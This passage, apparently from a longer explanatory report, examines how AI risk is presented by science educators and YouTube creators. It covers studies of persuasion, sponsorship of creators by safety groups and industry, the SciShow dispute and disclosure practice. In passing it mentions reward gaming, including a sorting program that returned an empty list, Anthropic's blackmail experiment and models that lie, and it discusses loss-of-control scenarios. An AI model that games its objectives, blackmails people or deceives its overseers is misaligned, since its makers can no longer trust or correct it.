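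Field also tried to change the experts' minds by giving each of them one of four readings at random. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. None had a significant effect, but the test was too small to show much. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, researchers have about a four in five chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.85, and few short texts have an effect that large.

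### Who comes to hear about the danger

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much an audience's views can depend on who attends. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

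The audience's average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 percent before Soares spoke to 56.9 percent afterward. The starting estimate was already 34 points above the AI researchers' mean in the 2023 survey, a gap more than five times as large as the change during the event. Some of the gap comes from differences in wording and timing. For example, the Harvard question asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Most of the rest probably reflects who chooses to attend a talk with that title. The Munk Debate's audience also mostly believed in the threat before anyone spoke.

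People new to the arguments changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Viewers of educator channels may be new to the arguments even if they can build a GPT, so a short explanation of the case for worry might affect them more than its length suggests.

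The survey can't show that the arguments caused the change. It had no comparison group. The speaker was also one of the researchers, and after listening to him for an hour, people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, even anonymously. A lecture that explained how machine learning works without mentioning danger might have quite different effects.

### Alarming headlines and human-like wording

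The evidence is better on whether alarming messages raise concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short lead text. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content rather than style.

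The existential-risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was modest, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but five headlines take only a minute or two to read.

Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether such warnings distract people from present harms, as critics complain, and found no consistent evidence that they do. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. They found no significant effect in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

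*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that cites the study, argues that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about others too. For individual readers, the results fit this view better than the idea that one worry distracts from another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders may behave differently because they have to divide limited money and attention.

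*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested wording separately from content. Most of the 815 participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of them got a version that described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think", and the other half got the same information in plainer language.

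The wording made little or no difference to what people believed about loss of control, jobs, safety testing or AI's effect on society. This suggests that a teacher's choice of verbs does little to frighten or reassure an audience, although hearing the same host talk that way for years could still have an effect.

Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more reliable because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after the reading. They asked different questions about safety testing each time, which could account for part of that change. The evidence on fear of losing control was inconclusive, and people's expectations about human jobs changed little or not at all.

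People therefore have separate worries about AI, and a video may affect some and not others. Someone may fear for their job and find talk of extinction silly. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organizations that want stronger public engagement with AI risk, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to move people to act, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. People may still be concerned about existential risk without acting on it, since around 60 percent tell pollsters that they are concerned about losing control of AI.

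None of these experiments compared a cheerful host with a serious one presenting the same facts. The evidence suggests that the content of a message matters more than its wording, but a host's manner includes much more than wording. When Károly Zsolnai-Fehér laughs at an AI that cheats, viewers may take the laughter as an expert's judgment that the cheating is harmless, but no one has measured whether they do.

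### An experiment that could settle the matter

Researchers could use public data from Hou and colleagues to get a first estimate of whether people become more afraid of losing control when an explanation of language models says that nobody fully understands how they work. The study randomly assigned participants to read either articles on language models that made this point or articles on recommendation systems. If such explanations do make people more afraid, the 337 people who read about language models should have become more worried than the 381 who read about recommendation systems. These groups are large enough to detect an effect of about 0.2. But the two sets of articles differ in many other ways, so a proper answer needs a new experiment.

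Researchers could randomly assign people to watch one of three videos of equal length, perhaps half an hour, all by the same teacher, such as Grant Sanderson. The first would be an ordinary lesson on how a language model works. The second would be the same lesson, but with five minutes of extra examples replaced by a segment on how little of a trained model's inner workings researchers can interpret. The third would be a control video on something unrelated, such as the geometry of soap bubbles, so that any difference in worry couldn't come from liking the teacher or from watching half an hour of mathematics.

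Participants would answer the same questions before the video, immediately afterward and a month later. The questions should cover extinction, permanent loss of control, jobs and fraud separately, as well as whether people accept the next-word argument. Two short quizzes would test whether participants had learned the mechanics and whether they knew the main safety arguments, so that researchers could see whether the two kinds of knowledge affect worry differently.

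If lessons calm people, viewers of the ordinary lesson should end up less worried than the control group. If opacity alarms them, viewers of the extra segment should end up more worried than the group that saw the ordinary lesson. The researchers should also report how many people became more worried and how many became less worried, because opposite changes could cancel out in the average.

To find out whether channels mainly attract people with settled views, researchers could ask participants which of several videos they would choose, then assign each person one at random. If people who would have picked the lesson already differ from the rest in how worried they are, and watching it barely changes their level of worry, selection explains most of the difference. The study should include both regular viewers of these channels and people who have never heard of them.

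Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 400 people per group. If 30 percent don't return after a month, researchers would have to start with about 570 per group, or 1,700 in all. Paying participants $15 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid, for a 45-minute first session and a ten-minute second session would cost roughly $22,000. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take four times as many people, but an effect that small might still matter for a lesson with millions of views.

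The month's delay is important because a video's effect on someone's answers can last only an afternoon. Even with the delay, the experiment would test one lesson, not years of watching the same host. To study longer exposure, researchers could pay people to follow a channel for six months, randomly assigning some to a machine learning channel and others to a channel about something else, though many participants would probably stop watching.

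## Should machine learning teachers cover AI risk, and who should pay for it?

Teachers have to decide what to include in a lesson without knowing how much it will change viewers' minds. Some now also have to decide whether to accept money for it, because campaigners on both sides of the AI debate pay video creators to reach their audiences.

### Reasons to cover it

Campaigners have trouble reaching people on their own. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from April 2026.

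A teacher can cover AI risk usefully without agreeing with ControlAI. Many viewers have already heard that AI might kill everyone, and they could use help from someone who understands the technology and isn't campaigning. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

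Some people who learn backpropagation from these channels will go on to build AI. 3Blue1Brown also helps its viewers find jobs through 3b1b Talent, a page it describes as "a virtual career fair". If any employers there develop advanced AI, Grant Sanderson has more reason than a calculus textbook writer to mention the dispute over its dangers.

Machine learning lessons also lead naturally to AI risk. A lesson on how training raises a score is incomplete unless it covers what happens when a higher score doesn't match what the designer intended. Teachers can show this in a few minutes, without making a forecast, using Andrej Karpathy's pelican jokes and the sorting program that returned an empty list.

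Teachers can also make risk one topic among several. Crash Course, an educational series from Hank and John Green's production company, Complexly, has a course on the futures of AI. It covers AI's history, its effects on workers and the environment, misinformation, surveillance, the consequences of unchecked development, and how governments might respond.

### Reasons to leave it out

Whether people will lose control of AI depends on companies, governments and future machines. Knowing how to compute a gradient doesn't answer that question, and specialists disagree about it. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" (Human-IST, *AI going rogue?*, 2026).

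The Post reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That can be reconciled with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 percent, because someone can take a 5 percent risk seriously without thinking it imminent. It is much harder to reconcile with Hubinger's estimate. A math teacher has no special ability to judge who is right.

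Covering extinction also leaves less time for other harms. The linguist Emily Bender calls AI companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks the warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers. Experiments with alarming headlines found no consistent sign that they distract readers in this way, but teachers still have to choose what fits in a half-hour lesson.

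Teachers who start covering AI danger will also feel pulled toward the titles that attract the most viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety on the channel Species, made one about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views.

A teacher who takes a side could also lose some viewers' trust. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the channel Internet of Bugs, calls the extinction theory "unsupported nonsense" in the notes to *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, but lists 3Blue1Brown's lessons among his sources.

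These are good reasons for teachers to be wary of forecasting, but poor reasons to skip reward gaming, which nobody disputes.

### How safety groups recruit creators

The Post's story opens in Berkeley at the end of the first Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for experienced video creators. Its dozen or so fellows included former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about books. During the program, they had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could be workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

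Safety groups were also approaching established science educators, including the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million subscribers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, had funded 30 media projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some of the resulting videos don't mention extinction and instead explain how researchers measure AI progress or show current models behaving unexpectedly.

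The critics in the story have different complaints. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, thinks money from both camps has polarized policymakers and drawn attention away from civil rights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who shares the movement's fears, worries that some of its members are "too cozy with AI companies".

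Frame's 60 percent rule is probably less important than the money fellows can get afterward. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, written by the program's organizers, reports that the first fellows made over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 each. It also reports that 60 percent of the fellows then got funding or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups. A fellow who decided halfway through that the danger was exaggerated would have had a financial reason to keep quiet. A second group of 14 followed, according to *Meet the Fellows*.

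A looser program had much the same result. Nearly 60 creators spent July 2026 in Berkeley at Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. They had to post a short video every day, on any subject. In Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, one organizer says he would encourage videos arguing against existential risk, but the reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one that did. Nobody needed to forbid dissent, since the fellows lived with people who worried about the risk and wanted to impress them. In October, the Center for AI Safety (2026) launched three more initiatives to mobilize creators and the music industry, among others.

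The AI industry's allies use the same methods. Build American AI, which opposes strict regulation, pays creators $5,000 a post and has over $140 million in political money behind it, according to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026). Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies over 80 people on X who were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favored the industry. Most of their posts carried no disclosure. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, but it has published its data. Such campaigns are easy to run because influencers don't have to follow journalists' ethical standards and many don't say who is paying them, according to a WIRED report reposted by Tech Oversight (2026).

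### The dispute over SciShow

SciShow, a science channel that Hank Green helped create, released *We've Lost Control of AI* in 2025. ControlAI paid for the video, which got 1.8 million views. In it, Green cites the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from 2023 whose signatories want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. At the end, he recommends ControlAI to viewers.

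Brown responded with *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. He objected to a comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, and to Green's account of Anthropic's test of whether its model could help with bioweapons. His later video extended the criticism to the channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill. ControlAI had approached Brown too, and he said it seemed to be "acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry".

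That quotation appears in fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025). The most damaging detail in the essay is that Green reads out the Statement on AI Risk almost word for word but drops "extinction". Viewers could easily think the signatories had warned about something milder. The omission is odd for a video paid for by ControlAI, which says in its *2025 Impact report* that it informs lawmakers "without mincing words".

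Other charges are weaker. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed the statement, so the essay is wrong to deny that multiple Nobel laureates did. Brown's complaint that Green left out the Global Call for AI Red Lines is stronger. That statement covers disinformation and mass unemployment and never mentions extinction, and Brown names eleven laureates who signed only that one. He also points out that Anthropic had turned off safeguards for the bioweapon test. Testers do this to learn what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, so the test misleads only if viewers think ordinary users would get the same answers.

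The propaganda charge is hard to believe. ControlAI lobbies for restrictions on superintelligence, while political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI spend money fighting people who share its fears. According to the essay, licensing rules would hurt free, open models and so protect the largest companies. That might well happen, but it doesn't make ControlAI their agent. Green is also an unlikely spokesman for the industry. Daily Dot quotes him saying that OpenAI had "launched a lawsuit magnet into the world" with its video generator Sora 2.

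The remaining complaint, in both the essay and Brown's notes, is that the payer's cause was also the subject of the lesson. When a gadget reviewer discusses tablets and then advertises a screen protector, the advertiser hasn't bought the review. In SciShow's case, according to the essay, "The video itself is the advertisement." Neither the essay nor the notes include an accusation that SciShow hid who paid.

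Green told the Post that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, where his guests included critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is a fair answer to the charge that he presents only one side, though many SciShow viewers won't have seen the interviews. He also said, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". So viewers who took the episode as a trusted host's personal warning about extinction were mistaken, and the missing word made the difference between his view and the sponsor's harder to notice.

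### Applying the same test to other money

The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder also received an offer and refused it. In *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), the blogger 4gravitons argues that the same offer would have been "totally reasonable for other YouTubers". On this view, people follow Hossenfelder for her judgment, which a sponsor would compromise, while educators pass on what is already known. Foundations have long paid for children's television on the same basis.

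This works for settled subjects, because anyone can check whether a program taught the alphabet correctly. It works for reward gaming too. But the chance of human extinction isn't settled, so a teacher who presents it is making a judgment, and a sponsor matters as much as it would for Hossenfelder. 虎嗅网 reports that the group that made the offer wouldn't say who was funding it, and that its script specified which papers to cite and how frightened she should look, which are terms no educator should accept.

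A useful test for any payment is whether the payer would be worse off if the video's conclusion were different, and whether the payer could have changed that conclusion.

| Money | Example | What the payer would like from viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety group funds an episode | ControlAI and SciShow | Worry, and pressure on lawmakers |
| AI supplier buys an advertisement | Lambda and Two Minute Papers | Enthusiasm for building with AI |
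| Employers recruit | 3b1b Talent | A good opinion of the employers |
| Viewers donate | Patreon, for 3Blue1Brown | More of what they already like |
| AI company pays a salary | Karpathy at Anthropic | Trust in the company |

An advertisement for computing power gives the sponsor no say over a video about a paper on simulated honey, as long as the host keeps control. The same advertisement would matter more in a video on whether to slow AI down. Recruiting partnerships are similar. Sanderson is open about his, and titled a December 2025 newsletter post "Recruiting, both for myself and for other companies (potentially yours)". The employers have no obvious stake in a lesson on entropy, but they might have one in a video that encourages people to go into math, so he would do well to mention them there.

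Viewer funding restricts teachers the least of these, though it can still influence what they say. 3Blue1Brown's supporters see videos early and give feedback, which probably makes the lessons clearer. But viewers who pay a host to debunk things may stop paying if the host starts agreeing with the experts. A salary restricts teachers the most, because an employer can rule out a subject.

### What disclosure a viewer needs

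Channels should disclose what a sponsor did as well as its name. According to its description, an earlier SciShow episode, *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, was produced "in partnership with the Future of Life Institute", but viewers can't tell from this whether the institute paid for the episode, wrote the script or only checked it. The description of MinuteEarth's *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All* opens with a link to ControlAI's campaign, so viewers learn what ControlAI wants them to do before they learn what part it played in the video.

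A spoken disclosure near the start of the video would be enough, such as "ControlAI, which lobbies for limits on superintelligence, paid for this video and commented on the script. We had the final say." This takes about ten seconds to say. The Post disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI in a parenthesis.

A viewer can then decide how far to trust the host's verdict. Suppose an independent teacher would call AI dangerous 80 percent of the time if it is, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. The strength of that verdict as evidence is

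0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Now suppose there is an even chance that a sponsor fixed the verdict in advance. The strength falls to

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.5

Someone who began at 20 percent should move to 50 percent after hearing the independent teacher, but only to about 27 percent after hearing the sponsored one. This discount applies only when viewers rely on the host's word. An experiment they can check is equally good evidence whoever paid for the video.

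Viewers also want to know whether creators use AI to make their videos. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Green apologized in August 2026 after fans accused him of doing so, and that he said he would make fewer videos. Complexly had already announced that it would become a nonprofit, which Tubefilter described as a way to build trust. That may reassure people about profits, but a nonprofit can still let a campaign group pay for an episode.

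### Three videos in a row

Lessons and safety explainers fill each other's gaps, as a viewer can see by watching three videos in order: Sanderson's short introduction to language models, Welch Labs' video on the network that adds two numbers with a clock, and *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* by the animation channel Rational Animations. The channel published the script for the third video in *RA x ControlAI video*. Arthur Frost wrote it with ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback, according to the post.

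Sanderson explains the training process, and Welch shows how hard it is to work out what even a tiny network has learned. Neither discusses what would happen if a very capable system pursued something its makers didn't want. Rational Animations starts with that question. Frost and Miotti argue that developers can catch today's models lying because the models are weaker than people, and that nobody knows how to control a system that isn't weaker than people.

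The explainer has little to offer on mechanism, and the lessons help viewers spot a mistake in it. To support the claim that a large enough model could do any intellectual task, the video shows the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function *f* on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error *ε*, there is a neural network *g* such that

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < *ε* for every input *x*

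Commenters objected that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the network, or that the network will be small enough to build. A giant lookup table could approximate the function too. For Sanderson's digit reader, even if each of the 784 pixels were only black or white, the table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, or about 10²³⁶. His network reads digits fairly well with 13,002 parameters, and the theorem doesn't explain why that is possible. One of the makers later agreed that the objection was broadly correct and called using the theorem an honest mistake, though the script's main author disagreed.

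Welch and Rational Animations also support different conclusions. The Rational Animations explainer presents extinction as the "default path" if companies keep building AI as they do now, though it allows that the future could go otherwise. But if researchers can barely explain how a network adds, they can't be sure whether a far larger one will be indifferent to people.

Another commenter argued that a model trained on human writing would probably keep some human conscience. Someone replied with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis implies that a brilliant but indifferent AI is possible, but an AI's actual goals depend on its training, mostly on post-training. Sanderson's introduction barely covers post-training, so viewers would benefit from watching the part of Karpathy's *Deep Dive* about pelican jokes before the explainer.

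Sanderson offers viewers more lessons, while Rational Animations asks them to support ControlAI. One commenter who liked the Rational Animations video thought it would have lasted better with general advice, because viewers might feel betrayed if ControlAI later misled them.
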